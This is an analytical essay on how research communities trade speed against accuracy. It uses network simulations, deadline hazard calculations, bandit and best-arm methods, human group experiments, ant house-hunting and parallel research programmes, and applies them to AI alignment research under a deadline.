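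When the researchers told each other how strongly they supported each theory, the 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory before the simulation ended at round 600. When they kept this to themselves, the 20 did not become that certain by the end. Sharing only what they expected under each theory made the 20 change their minds more slowly than not communicating at all. When they shared both kinds of belief, the change spread faster in a complete network than in a ring, where support for oxygen was still rising at the end.

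Dense communication did no harm here because the simulated researchers could not lose either theory. They received evidence about both whatever they believed, unlike researchers in a bandit model. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether keeping an out-of-favour theory is useful, and they suggest letting the researchers choose their own experiments next. Keeping a second theory in mind probably takes little time, but where evidence comes only from deliberate tests, somebody still has to run them.

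### Dividing people and money between approaches

A community that works on several approaches has fewer people for each. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect each approach to slow down less than in proportion to the people it loses. The paper models knowledge as a ladder. Each researcher acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. She either innovates, which takes her up one rung, or assimilates a colleague's work, which takes her up to that colleague's rung if it is higher.

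In the first version, everyone knows who is ahead. The researchers on the highest rung innovate, and everyone else catches up with them. Just after a discovery, only one person is on the new highest rung. Each action by someone lower down moves that person to the top, until someone already there acts and makes the next discovery. In a community of N researchers, this takes about √(πN/2) actions on average. The community performs N actions per unit of time, so it climbs about √(2N/π) rungs in that time. A community of 100 climbs about 8 rungs per unit of time, and one of 10,000 climbs about 80. A hundred times as many people therefore make progress only ten times as fast, because most of them are catching up.

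Under the same square-root relationship between researchers and progress, dividing a community slows each approach less than proportionally. If 100 researchers split evenly between four approaches, each approach has a quarter of the people but advances half as fast as a single approach would with all 100. This assumes that no approach depends on discoveries made in another. Nunn and colleagues suspect that real knowledge branches like a tree, with similar dynamics along each branch.

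In the second version, nobody knows who is ahead. Each researcher spends a fixed share of her actions on innovating and otherwise consults a colleague at random. Nunn and colleagues' formulas put the best share at about 95 per cent for two researchers, falling to about 72 per cent as the community grows without limit. Researchers in larger communities should therefore spend more time learning from others. Yet even a community of unlimited size advances only about 1.44 times as fast as a person working alone, so it matters a lot whether people know whose work to read. The model has no wrong discoveries, so it applies to the speed of progress along an approach, not to the risk of choosing a bad one.

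Funders can divide a research community among rival approaches without restricting what its members read. Wu and O'Connor consider this one of the most promising ways to preserve diversity. A funder could spend most of its money on the approaches that look best and reserve smaller amounts for others. It could reserve more where accuracy is very important and less where people need to settle quickly on a decent answer. Results would still spread just as fast, so the main drawback is that the leading approach gets less money and fewer people.

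A plan to fund rival approaches is easier to carry out in a field with one main funder than in one with many. Where there are many, a funder could look at what the others support and choose something else. Businesses, which pay for about 72 per cent of research and development in the United States, are harder to include because they have different incentives.

Researchers may also disagree about which approaches are promising, and reviewers tend to prefer safe and familiar proposals. Wu and O'Connor suggest weighted lotteries for such cases. The funder first rejects the clearly weak proposals, perhaps accepts a few exceptional ones, and draws lots among the rest, with better odds for the approaches it prefers. Wu and O'Connor recommend lotteries only where researchers genuinely disagree and the community has time to explore.

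Some laboratories can't easily change direction because they depend on expensive equipment or years of training. Funders can give long-term grants to a few that work on unpopular approaches, so that nobody has to rebuild them if the favoured approach fails. Their researchers take a personal risk, since they are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it. Wu and O'Connor think these researchers may deserve compensation.

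Some of this protection may be worth making permanent if the best approach can change over time. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2024) models people who learn quickly from their close contacts. When conditions changed fast enough, people connected only by these strong links did little better in the long run than if they had chosen at random. Networks that also contained weak links adapted better.

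Wu and O'Connor advise against slowing communication in general, because people often cannot tell beforehand whether a question is hard enough for the slowdown to help. They make an exception for temporary isolation, which the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration used when producing the first image of a black hole. Its four imaging teams worked separately, each with its own method. They tried their algorithms on test data, made images from the real observations, and only then compared the results. Because the images were similar, the collaboration could be more confident that one team's mistake had not influenced the others.

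This kind of isolation need not take much extra time, because the teams work in parallel and agree in advance when to compare results. It does require the extra labour of answering one question four times. Unlike the other mechanisms, it checks one answer by several methods and does not keep rival theories alive. It also cannot reveal an error in the data that all the teams share.

Preserving disagreement also gives outsiders something to exploit. Tobacco interests paid for research on asbestos to cast doubt on whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. When researchers use a variety of methods, a company can create doubt without dishonest scientists by funding those whose methods tend to produce convenient results. The public may then think a question is open long after the evidence has settled it, and governments may delay action. For this reason, Wu and O'Connor do not want funders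 to support diversity everywhere. They see no need to promote further disagreement about whether humans are warming the climate, and they suggest that funders might sometimes do better to spend less on fringe research.

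## What a deadline does to the tradeoff

Under a deadline, a community needs to maximise its probability of reaching the right consensus in time, which depends on both speed and accuracy. In the published simulations, a deadline favours dense networks unless it is very distant or a wrong consensus does great harm. But the mathematics of search under time limits suggests that a community can avoid much of the tradeoff if its members divide the work in advance, because they can then be fast and accurate while sharing results only a few times.

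### The probability of being right in time

Suppose the deadline has a constant hazard rate h, meaning that if it has not fallen yet, it has the same small probability h of falling in each round. The probability that it is still to come after t rounds is then about e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. If a community reaches the right consensus with probability a and takes t rounds to do so, its probability of being right in time is roughly

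a × e^(−ht)

A sparse network with accuracy a₂ and time t₂ does better than a dense one with accuracy a₁ and time t₁ if h is less than

ln(a₂/a₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The deadline arrives after an average of 1/h rounds. For small differences, the formula therefore means that a 1 per cent gain in accuracy justifies a delay of up to about 1 per cent of that time.

In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations of 100 researchers, the complete network was 99.12 per cent accurate and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle was 100 per cent accurate and took 1,977. The cycle therefore does better only if h, the chance that the deadline arrives in a given round, is below about 4.5 in a million, which means the deadline is more than 221,000 rounds away on average.

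The limit on h is higher for smaller communities, which gain more from a sparse network. Two corners of Zollman's chart of six-person networks represent a fast network that is right 80 per cent of the time after 200 rounds and a slow one that is right 90 per cent of the time after 1,400. The slow network does better if h is below about 98 in a million, which is about 22 times the limit for 100 researchers. This result is only a rough guide, because there may be no actual network at either corner.

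The table converts these limits into calendar time.

| Length of a round | Average wait above which the cycle of 100 does better | Average wait above which the slow six-person network does better |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 4,200 years | 195 years |
| One day | 610 years | 28 years |
| One hour | 25 years | 14 months |

With weekly rounds, no plausible deadline for transformative AI is far enough away to justify either sparse network. Hourly rounds would require automated experiments, but they might give the small community enough time to use the slower network.

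The formula uses average times because the full distributions are unpublished. It therefore understates how often a network whose times vary a lot is right in time, since quick runs raise that chance more than slow runs lower it. Suppose half the cycle's runs took 100 rounds and half took 3,854, also an average of 1,977. At a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, the cycle would be right in time in 46 per cent of cases, instead of the 14 per cent the formula gives. At a hazard rate of 4.5 in a million the difference is negligible, so the limit for 100 researchers hardly changes.

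### When a wrong consensus does harm

So far, a wrong consensus has counted as no worse than a missed deadline. Now let a correct consensus in time be worth 1, a wrong one cost L, and no consensus cost nothing. The value of a network is then about

(a − (1 − a) × L) × e^(−ht)

At a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000, the complete network of 100 is worth about 0.989 − 0.0088L, where L is the harm of a wrong consensus divided by the benefit of a correct one. The cycle is worth 0.821, so it is the better choice once L exceeds about 19.

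| Hazard rate per round | Complete network right in time | Cycle right in time | Cycle is better if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.1% | 99.8% | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.1% | 98.0% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.9% | 82.1% | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.2% | 13.8% | 97 |

If L is above about 113, the complete network is worth less than having no consensus, so the cycle is better at any hazard rate.

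With six people, the complete network has a higher error rate, which makes caution easier to justify. At a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, the slow six-person network is better than the fast one once L exceeds about 3. A field with few independent groups, where a wrong answer would be dangerous, could therefore have reason to go slowly even if the deadline is fairly near.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that failing to reach consensus does no harm. If researchers are still divided at the deadline, an AI developer may go ahead with whatever method is cheapest. Let C be the harm from this outcome. At a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000, the cycle of 100 is better only if L exceeds about 19 + 20C. The cycle misses the deadline about 18 per cent of the time, while the complete network agrees on a wrong answer less than 1 per cent of the time. If failing to reach consensus is more than about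 a twentieth as bad as reaching a wrong consensus, the complete network is better however large L is.

The argument for slow exploration under a deadline therefore depends on a safe default, a low-harm action that decision makers will take if researchers have not agreed in time. For an AI developer, the default might be to postpone a release. Without one, a research community that avoids a wrong consensus by missing the deadline may have gained very little.

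### When a correct minority is enough

A company can adopt a method that a few groups have shown to work, even if most of the field prefers another. It then has to wait only for those groups to build a convincing case, which may take much less time than reaching consensus.

In the cycle of 100, three neighbours who all test the better treatment from the start would need roughly 400 rounds to become almost certain of it. If the decision makers always recognise such a group and adopt its method, the cycle does better than the complete network at hazard rates up to about 23 in a million, five times the earlier limit. At a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000, it does better once L exceeds about 3 instead of 19. If the decision makers recognise the group only half the time and otherwise wait for consensus, L must exceed about 11. The complete network gains almost nothing from decision makers who can recognise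 such a group, because it agrees in 20 rounds and, when it agrees on the worse treatment, nobody is left testing the better one.

Recognising the right minority is difficult. The complete network's consensus is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, so decision makers who back the wrong group more than about once in a hundred times would make fewer mistakes by following that consensus.

Early confidence is a poor guide to which answer is right. The 2024 paper *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* models large groups of people who gather evidence independently and decide when they are sure enough. The first to decide are those who started closest to a decision, whichever answer is right, while late decisions reflect the evidence and are more likely to be correct. The first to decide are also the most accurate only when nobody starts out biased and some people have better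 evidence than others.

Shared evidence makes early decisions less accurate. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (2023) models people who have some observations in common and others of their own. The first decisions mostly follow the shared observations, and if those are misleading, private evidence takes time to correct the error. So a company that wants to rely on a minority should check how that minority got its results and whether they depend on data everyone else also uses.

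### How much evidence to wait for

A community can also respond to a deadline by changing how much evidence it requires. The basic theory comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. The Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* presents the test as a way to decide when to stop collecting information. After each result, the researcher divides its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. She stops when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold.

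In Zollman's example of four medical researchers, each result multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, so Wald's test reduces to counting. The researchers adopt the new treatment when favourable results lead by k and drop it when unfavourable ones lead by k. If they start at even odds, they choose wrongly with probability 1/(1 + 1.5^k). Without a deadline, they can make that probability as small as they like by waiting for a larger lead.

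With a deadline, scientists can require too much evidence. The table shows the lead that gives the best chance of choosing correctly in time, assuming that the hazard rate per result is constant and that a missed deadline counts as a failure.

| Hazard rate per result | Best lead | Chance of error if they finish | Average results needed without a deadline | Chance of being right in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
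| 0.1% | 11 | 1.1% | 54 | 94% |
| 1% | 5 | 12% | 19 | 74% |
| 10% | 1 | 40% | 1 | 54% |

At a hazard rate of 10 per cent, the researchers should act on a single result, even though it will be wrong two times in five.

With a constant hazard rate, the best lead does not change over time, because researchers who are still waiting face the same future they did at the start. It does change if the deadline becomes more likely as time passes. Frazier and Yu's *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* proves that for a large class of uncertain deadlines, the required evidence never rises and typically falls over time. Wald's fixed thresholds are the special case with no deadline.

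Further evidence is less useful to a researcher near a fixed deadline because the little she can still collect may not be enough to change her decision. With one result left, Zollman's researchers can change their decision only if their probability that the new treatment is better lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone at 0.7 would fall to 0.61 after an unfavourable result and still choose the new treatment. With two results left, the range is 0.31 to 0.69, and with five it is 0.12 to 0.88. If waiting has any downside, researchers outside the range should decide at once.

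In Frazier and Yu's simulations, each observation had a 45 or 55 per cent chance of being positive, depending on which hypothesis was true, and the deadline fell after 40 observations on average. When they made the deadline less certain but kept the same average, the best policy was to settle for weaker evidence sooner, because the danger of running out of time began earlier. A higher penalty for missing the deadline had the same effect, but the shift grew only with the logarithm of the penalty.

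Their proof assumes that missing the deadline is at least half as bad as choosing wrongly. Otherwise someone who is unsure might prefer to let the deadline pass, and the best policy could be to demand more evidence as it approaches. The assumption fails in many of the cases where a wrong consensus does great harm. If having no consensus does no harm, a missed deadline loses 1 and a wrong consensus loses 1 + L, both compared with a correct consensus, so the assumption fails whenever L is greater than 1. At L = 19, missing the deadline is only a twentieth as bad as being wrong, and a community has no general reason to lower its standards as time runs out.

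Under a very tight deadline, evidence hardly affects the decision. *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024) proves that as the deadline tightens, the probability that a person decides in line with her initial bias approaches 1, even if the evidence tends to point the other way. A rushed community will mostly settle on what it already believed. Zollman recommends well-connected groups when speed is very important or the initial estimates are probably close to the truth.

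### Exploring when only the final answer counts

Economists usually assume that people discount the future, giving later payoffs less weight. A constant hazard rate has the same effect, since a later payoff may never arrive. In a bandit problem, the hazard makes exploration less attractive because there is less time to use what one learns.

Suppose an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients. A new one has a 10 per cent chance of curing 60 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of curing only 45 per cent, and one round of trials would reveal its true rate. On average, the new treatment cures 46.5 per cent, so the trial lowers the expected cure rate by 3.5 percentage points in that round. If the new treatment is better, the trial raises the cure rate by 10 points in every later round, which averages out to an expected gain of one point per round. The trial is therefore worth running if doctors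 expect more than 3.5 later rounds. They can expect nine if each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, but only 2.3 if that chance is 30 per cent.

Much of the payoff from alignment research comes when a developer uses the answer. Testing a poor method takes time and money but need not harm anyone. Statisticians call this kind of problem best-arm identification, where an "arm" is one of the options being tested. Since the community gains nothing from using its favourite option early, it has no reason to stop testing the others until the evidence against them is good. A near deadline reduces the total number of tests but not necessarily the share that should go to exploration.

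Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, distinguish two versions of the problem. In the fixed-confidence version, the researcher keeps running trials until she can guarantee an error rate below a chosen level. In the fixed-budget version, she runs a set number of trials and then names the option that looks best, without having to prove that it is. A community with a known deadline faces the fixed-budget version.

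Standard methods for a fixed budget drop options in stages. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) describes two. Successive Rejects drops the worst-performing option after each stage, and Sequential Halving drops the worse half. With eight options and 240 trials, for example, Sequential Halving could give ten trials to each of the eight, 20 to each of the best four, and 40 to each of the last two. The two finalists would get 70 trials each, compared with 30 if the researchers divided the trials equally. The method would not drop any option before it had ten trials, even if its first few results were bad.

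The number of trials a community needs depends mostly on how similar the options are. As a rough rule, it takes 1/Δ² trials to rule out an option that is worse than the best by a gap Δ, so halving the gap quadruples the number of trials.

Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the problem is no harder with a fixed budget than with fixed confidence, apart from logarithmic factors. Their method divides the budget into stages, the first of which requires far more certainty than the researcher is likely to reach. With four stages, the permitted error rates might be 1/256, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2. If a stage uses up its share of the budget without reaching the required certainty, the researcher stops it and tries again with a looser standard. She accepts the first answer that meets its stage's standard. They also give a version for a researcher who does not know when she will have to answer, which is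 closer to alignment researchers' situation.

Planned testing would greatly improve the complete network of 100. Suppose all its members agree to test the new treatment for a set number of rounds and then adopt whichever treatment the pooled results favour. If each treatment is initially equally likely to be the better one, they choose the worse one about 2.3 per cent of the time after 10 rounds, 0.23 per cent after 20 and 0.03 per cent after 30. At a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000, stopping after 30 rounds gives a 99.7 per cent chance of being right in time, compared with 98.9 per cent for the unplanned complete network and 82 per cent for the cycle.

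### Working in parallel with few exchanges

In the planned test of two treatments, the 100 researchers would need to exchange results only once, at the end. Problems with many options are harder to divide, because researchers who work alone for too long waste time on options that others have already ruled out. In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013) asked how much faster k players can find a good option than one player can, and how often they have to communicate.

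A simple majority vote does not speed up the search, because it is reliable only if each player has a reasonable chance of finding the best option alone, and that takes about as long as it would for a single player. Hillel and colleagues instead give each player a random subset of the options. Each player spends half of her time finding the best option in her subset and the other half testing that option further. All players then announce their choice and its average result. They discard options that few players chose and pick the one with the best pooled average among the rest.

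With 144 players and 40 options, for example, each player would examine 20 options, and an option would need more than 12 supporters to stay on the list. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, k players using this method are about √k times as fast as one player, or 12 times as fast in this example. Hillel and colleagues proved that no method with a single exchange at the end can do much better in general.

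A few more exchanges recover nearly all the benefit of working together. In another of their methods, the players divide the testing of all remaining options equally and drop the clearly inferior ones after each exchange, using a stricter standard each time. With k players, this is about k times as fast as one player working alone, the same speed as if they shared every result immediately. The number of exchanges grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. To find an option within 0.01 of the best, the players need at most eight exchanges.

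*Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) presents a method for working within a fixed amount of time. Its speed depends on the number of exchanges but not on how similar the options are. When K players work for R periods and communicate between periods, the group is about K^((R−1)/R) times as fast as one player. For 144 players, this gives the following speeds, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

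| Exchanges | Speed compared with one player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 42 |
| 4 | 53 |
| 9 | 88 |

Tao and colleagues also proved that when the best options are very similar, a group that knows how much time it has can reach nearly full speed with fewer exchanges than a group that must guarantee a given level of confidence. So a known deadline makes it easier to plan separate work.

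In these methods, players keep testing their assigned options between exchanges, regardless of what the others have found. This protects neglected approaches, as a sparse network does, but everyone still sees every result at the next exchange. A research field could similarly assign approaches to groups for six months at a time and compare results at the end of each period.

The groups would have to decide whether everyone must end up with the right answer. *The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification* (2026) covers players who coordinate by signalling that an option should be eliminated. With a fixed budget and M players, requiring every player to be right makes the guaranteed limit on the error probability M times as high, because one player's mistake counts as a failure for the whole group. If the players can continue until they are confident, the requirement adds only a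 logarithmic amount of time. Insisting on full consensus therefore has a bigger downside when the deadline is fixed, which is another reason for decision makers to accept a well-supported answer from part of the field.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

Choosing a network requires knowing the shape of the deadline's distribution as well as the average wait. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at round 100 or round 10,000, so the average wait is 5,050 rounds. If nearly all of the cycle's runs take between 100 and 10,000 rounds, the cycle reaches the correct consensus before the deadline about half the time. With a constant hazard rate and the same average wait, it would do so 68 per cent of the time. The complete network does so about 99 per cent of the time in both cases.

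Frazier and Yu's proof does not cover someone who expects transformative AI either within a few years or much later, because they assume that the deadline never becomes less likely as time passes. If the early date passes without transformative AI, researchers then have a long time left and can raise their standards again. Forecasters disagree about which kind of timeline is realistic, so a research community may need a plan that it can change.

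Frazier and Yu also assume that the deadline does not depend on the evidence or on which hypothesis is true. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016) notes the same assumption in earlier models of decisions under uncertain deadlines. The assumption may well fail in AI, where a convincing safety result could lead a company to release a system sooner, and an alarming one could make it wait. Research that tends to postpone the deadline is worth more than these formulas suggest.

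The calculations for the simulated networks also assume that the new treatment is better. If it isn't, the cycle only adds delay. If only one new treatment in five is better and the delay is the same in every case, the cycle of 100 is worthwhile only when the hazard rate is below about 0.9 in a million, down from 4.5 in a million.

Correlated errors can lower the value of L at which the cycle becomes the better choice. Suppose that 10 per cent of the time all researchers rely on a test that makes the wrong answer look right. Both networks lose a tenth of their accuracy, so the hazard rate at which they are equally good stays the same. But at a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000, the cycle becomes the better choice once L exceeds about 6, instead of 19. This is because the cycle reaches the deadline without agreement more often, not because it is better at detecting the faulty test. Failing to agree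 helps only if the decision makers then do something safer than what the researchers would have recommended.

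## Experiments on groups that must decide in limited time

Slow communication looks better in some experiments with human groups than in the deadline calculations. In a contest between data scientists, sparsely connected groups were behind after the first round but ahead about halfway through. In another experiment, groups that shared their results only occasionally found the best answer more often than groups that shared constantly, and did about as well on average. But in a large series of experiments with groups of 16, groups with fast communication did better. All these tasks were short, and most gave every answer an exact score.

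### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers that each earned a score, and showed them the guesses and scores of their neighbours in a network. Groups did best in networks made up of local cliques when the problem needed broad exploration, and in networks with more long-distance links when it needed less. In one of the experiments, group members tended to settle on similar numbers even when a different number was equally good. Agreement in such a group is therefore weak evidence that it has found the only good answer.

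In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web-based experiments with 16 people each. Players had 15 rounds to search a map for hidden oil, and those in a network saw the results of three others. Groups did better in networks that spread information quickly, even though the problem had features expected to favour slow ones. Mason and Watts attribute this to when players chose to explore, which depended partly on the network and partly on how much better the best peak on the map was than the others.

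Later papers describe this result in different ways. *Copy or collaborate?*, a 2025 simulation study, quotes the finding that efficient networks did "unambiguously better". *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) cites the same experiment as evidence that people in tight clusters copy each other too much and settle on a poor answer. Both descriptions can be right, because an efficient network does not need many links, only few steps between any two members. People in a tight cluster mostly hear from the same few colleagues, so news from elsewhere reaches them late. Everyone in the networks had the same number of contacts, so the experiment did not compare dense networks with sparse ones. The result fits the simulations by Grim and colleagues, in which a few long-distance links saved time without much loss of accuracy.

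The results of the two experiments still conflict on whether cliques help with problems that need broad exploration, possibly because players copied in different ways. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found in simulations that slow networks do better when people copy their most successful neighbour, and fast ones do better when people follow the majority.

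### A contest between data scientists

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) used a task closer to research. They recruited 180 data scientists and statisticians for eight trials, seven with two groups of 10 and one with two groups of 20. Both groups in a trial received the same prediction problem and the same starting solutions. In one trial, players predicted a large company's weekly sales using any combination of 14 variables, which allows 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a player could add or remove one variable or copy another player's whole model. If a change made the model worse, the software restored the earlier version, so players could easily get stuck on a local peak.

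One group in each trial had a complete network. The other formed a ring in which each player saw the models of the four nearest players. Brackbill and Centola showed members of the complete network only the four best models in their group, so that everyone had the same amount to read.

After the first round, the average model in the complete networks was 69 per cent better than in the rings. In that round, 64 per cent of the players in the complete networks had copied the best model available, so most of each group was then searching from the same model. By round 8, an average of 58 per cent of the players in the rings had a better model than anyone in the rival group, and by the end 84 per cent did. The rings found the best possible model in four of the eight trials, while the complete networks never found it. The ring's best model was better than the complete network's in every trial. If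 the network made no difference, the same kind of network would win all eight trials only about once in 128 times.

The players in the rings found 36 per cent more distinct models without exploring more often, because their starting points were more varied.

The ring's delay was far shorter than in Zollman's model, where some sparse networks take several times as long as dense ones. One likely reason is that the scores were exact, so a player who saw a better model could adopt it at once instead of waiting for hundreds of noisy results. Throughout the contest, the best model in the rings was on average better than the best in the complete network, so someone who needed only one good model would have had no reason to prefer the complete network, even early on.

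The design may exaggerate the harm of dense communication. The complete network's leader board directed everyone to the same four models, but researchers in a large, open field read different parts of the literature. Brackbill and Centola also limit their conclusion to settings where people search in small steps and are under pressure to improve at every step. They note that experiments without these conditions have produced conflicting results.

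### Sharing results at intervals

A community can also alternate between working separately and sharing everything. Bernstein and colleagues asked groups of three people to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Each group had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds, so a trial took at most about 14 minutes. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes in every round after the first. In others, they saw them only in every third round, or never.

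| | Constant sharing | Sharing every third round | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Share of rounds in which a player had a nearly correct route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Chance of improving a nearly correct route in a round | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

The difference between 48.3 and 44.1 per cent could easily be chance. But the groups that never shared had worse routes on average. Those that shared every third round did about as well as those that shared constantly. This average covers all 17 rounds, so the groups that shared at intervals cannot have lost much time at the start.

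Multiplying the last two rows of the table gives how often players improved a nearly correct route, meaning one with 22 or 23 of its 25 legs right. They did so in about 5 of every 1,000 rounds with constant sharing, 9 with sharing at intervals and 6 with no sharing. Constant sharers often came close to the answer but then explored too little, whereas people working alone explored well but seldom had a good route to start from.

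Players improved their routes most when they saw each other's routes after working separately for a period. Even the leading player improved more in these rounds, although she had no better route to copy. Her partners' routes were worse overall but contained correct legs that hers lacked, and there were more of these legs to find after the players had worked separately.

The advantage disappeared when Bernstein and colleagues let players reload their own best route with one click. Players then tried 20 to 29 per cent fewer different routes. Their average results improved, but groups found the shortest route in 38 to 39 per cent of trials however often they shared. Researchers also nearly always keep their best earlier results, in papers and in code, so periods of separate work may do little for a field in which every group spends them refining its last success. Assigning approaches to the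 groups beforehand, as Hillel and colleagues do with their players' options, might prevent this.

Bernstein and colleagues do not expect sharing at intervals to help on simple problems, which need little exploration, or on problems so irregular that part of one good answer is useless in another. Alignment approaches that a developer can combine, such as interpretability and control, probably fall between those extremes.

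### When the early evidence is misleading

Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), in *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, studied groups whose first clues favoured the wrong answer. They recruited 1,620 people online, put them in groups of nine, and gave each group 15 minutes to solve a fictional murder. Players searched for clues by keyword, passed them on, and saw their network neighbours' answers and confidence.

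For the first five minutes, the clues pointed to an innocent suspect. Over the next five minutes, players could find enough evidence to identify the murderer, but most still named the innocent suspect and fewer than 10 per cent named the murderer. After ten minutes, everyone received a clue that ruled out the innocent suspect.

The table shows how many of the nine players had the right answer at the end. Each network had 30 groups. For comparison, Shore and colleagues assembled 90 artificial groups from players who had received nothing from anyone else.

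| Network | Average number right | Median number right |
|---|---|---|
| One player in the middle, linked to the other eight | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| A central group linked to players at the edge | 4.4 | 4 |
| Complete network | 3.5 | 1 |
| Three linked teams of three | 3.2 | 3 |
| No contact | 3.2 | 3 |

Groups in the complete network varied widely around their average. Given the median, the worse half averaged at most one right answer per group, so the better half must have averaged at least six. Full communication spread the right answer to nearly everyone in some groups and kept nearly everyone blaming the innocent suspect in others.

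Groups with one player in the middle had few of these very bad outcomes. The eight outer players could not see each other's answers, so they felt less pressure to conform, and some changed their minds when new clues appeared. The player in the middle could then learn from them and pass on the right answer. This network has only 8 of the 36 possible links, but no two members are more than two steps apart. It worked because the player in the middle took in the others' answers. In a variant where a central group influenced the others but heard less from them, an average of only 3.1 players were right, about the same as with no contact.

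The evidence that one central player is better than a complete network is mixed. The difference in averages is only weakly significant, while the difference among the worst groups is much clearer. The two networks also perform almost equally well if success means that at least five of the nine players are right. The medians imply that exactly 15 of the 30 groups with a central player did this, compared with at most 14 of the 30 fully connected groups. The central player therefore helped groups avoid a wrong consensus more than it helped them reach a right one, which matters most when decision makers have a safe default.

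Timing affected whether groups got the right answer more than their communication network did. If the game had ended after ten minutes, most groups would have been wrong whatever their network, because few players had yet acted on the evidence already available.

### Ants that lower their standards in an emergency

House-hunting ants adjust the tradeoff between speed and accuracy according to how urgently they need a nest. Scouts of the rock ant, *Temnothorax albipennis*, inspect possible sites and lead nestmates one at a time to promising ones. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality of a fluctuating resource* explains that once enough ants have gathered at a site, they switch to carrying the rest of the colony there, which is much faster than leading them. The required number of ants, called the quorum, acts as the colony's standard of evidence.

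Nigel Franks and colleagues reported in 2003 that ant colonies chose a nest sooner in harsh conditions than in benign ones, but distinguished less well between good and poor nests. In harsh conditions, the colonies lowered the quorum and accepted a nest on the judgement of fewer ants. Their mistakes did not come from overlooking the better nest, because they had discovered all the available nests before they began to move. According to Frazier and Yu's calculations, a similar response is best when missing a deadline becomes more harmful.

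The ants can also correct a hurried choice. Colonies keep surveying their surroundings after they settle, and move again if they find a sufficiently better nest. An AI developer can correct a hurried release only if it can still withdraw or replace the system.

Ants also benefit from exploring before they have to move. Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2010), in *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering*, found that colonies that already knew their surroundings decided faster and more accurately and were less likely to split up. This is a reason for researchers to test several approaches before anyone has to choose between them. The way ants set their quorum is harder to copy, because natural selection has adjusted it over a vast number of emergencies. Alignment researchers may face a decision about transformative AI only once, without knowing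 how much evidence is enough.

### From minutes to years

When applying these experiments to research, it makes more sense to count rounds than minutes. Suppose a round of research, from an idea to a result others can read, takes six months. The data scientists' rings were clearly ahead by round 8, which would be after four years of research, or after eight months if a round takes one month. Sharing in every third round would mean sharing every 18 months with six-month rounds and every three months with one-month rounds. These conversions assume that a research problem takes about as many rounds as a puzzle designed for a single sitting, and a hard problem could easily take far more.

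Changing direction was also much easier in these experiments than it is in research, since a data scientist in the contest could adopt a rival's model with one click. Real fields therefore probably abandon approaches more slowly, which would make dense communication less harmful but premature agreement harder to undo.

The most important difference between these experiments and alignment research is how people learn whether an answer is good. In the number, oil, modelling and route tasks, players saw a score for every attempt, and a higher score meant a better answer. Copying the leader could trap a group on a local peak, but it never made the copier's own answer worse. Alignment researchers cannot rely on a higher test score to mean a better answer.

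The murder mystery is closer to the situation of alignment researchers, because players had to interpret evidence that was misleading at first. But the mystery had one known solution, and the experimenters made sure a decisive clue reached everyone with five minutes left. In alignment, the decisive evidence may come only after a system is in use, and researchers may not agree that it is decisive.

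## What urgent research programmes of the past did

The leaders of the Manhattan Project and the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, two of the fastest large research efforts on record, paid for several approaches at once instead of choosing one early. They dropped, added or combined approaches as results came in. Pursuing several at once is expensive but takes little extra time. It worked because tests could show within months which approaches were succeeding, and because somebody could act on the results. Mistakes lasted much longer in the dispute over whether Covid-19 spreads through the air and in research on peptic ulcers, where good tests were lacking or nobody was in charge.

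### Buying time with money

In a parallel effort, an organisation works on several approaches at once, although success with any one of them would be enough. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) traces the idea to economists at RAND, a research institute that studied the US Air Force's weapons programmes in the 1950s. One of these economists, Richard Nelson, recommended parallel efforts in 1959 for cases where scientists know too little to choose an approach with confidence and have no time to try them in turn. When they had more time, he thought they should do more background research before developing anything.

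Suppose each approach takes two years, costs $1 billion and has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. Running two at once gives a 75 per cent chance of success after two years, and running four gives 94 per cent. Trying the same four in turn, stopping at the first success, also gives a 94 per cent chance but could take eight years. It would cost about $1.9 billion on average, compared with $4 billion for running all four at once.

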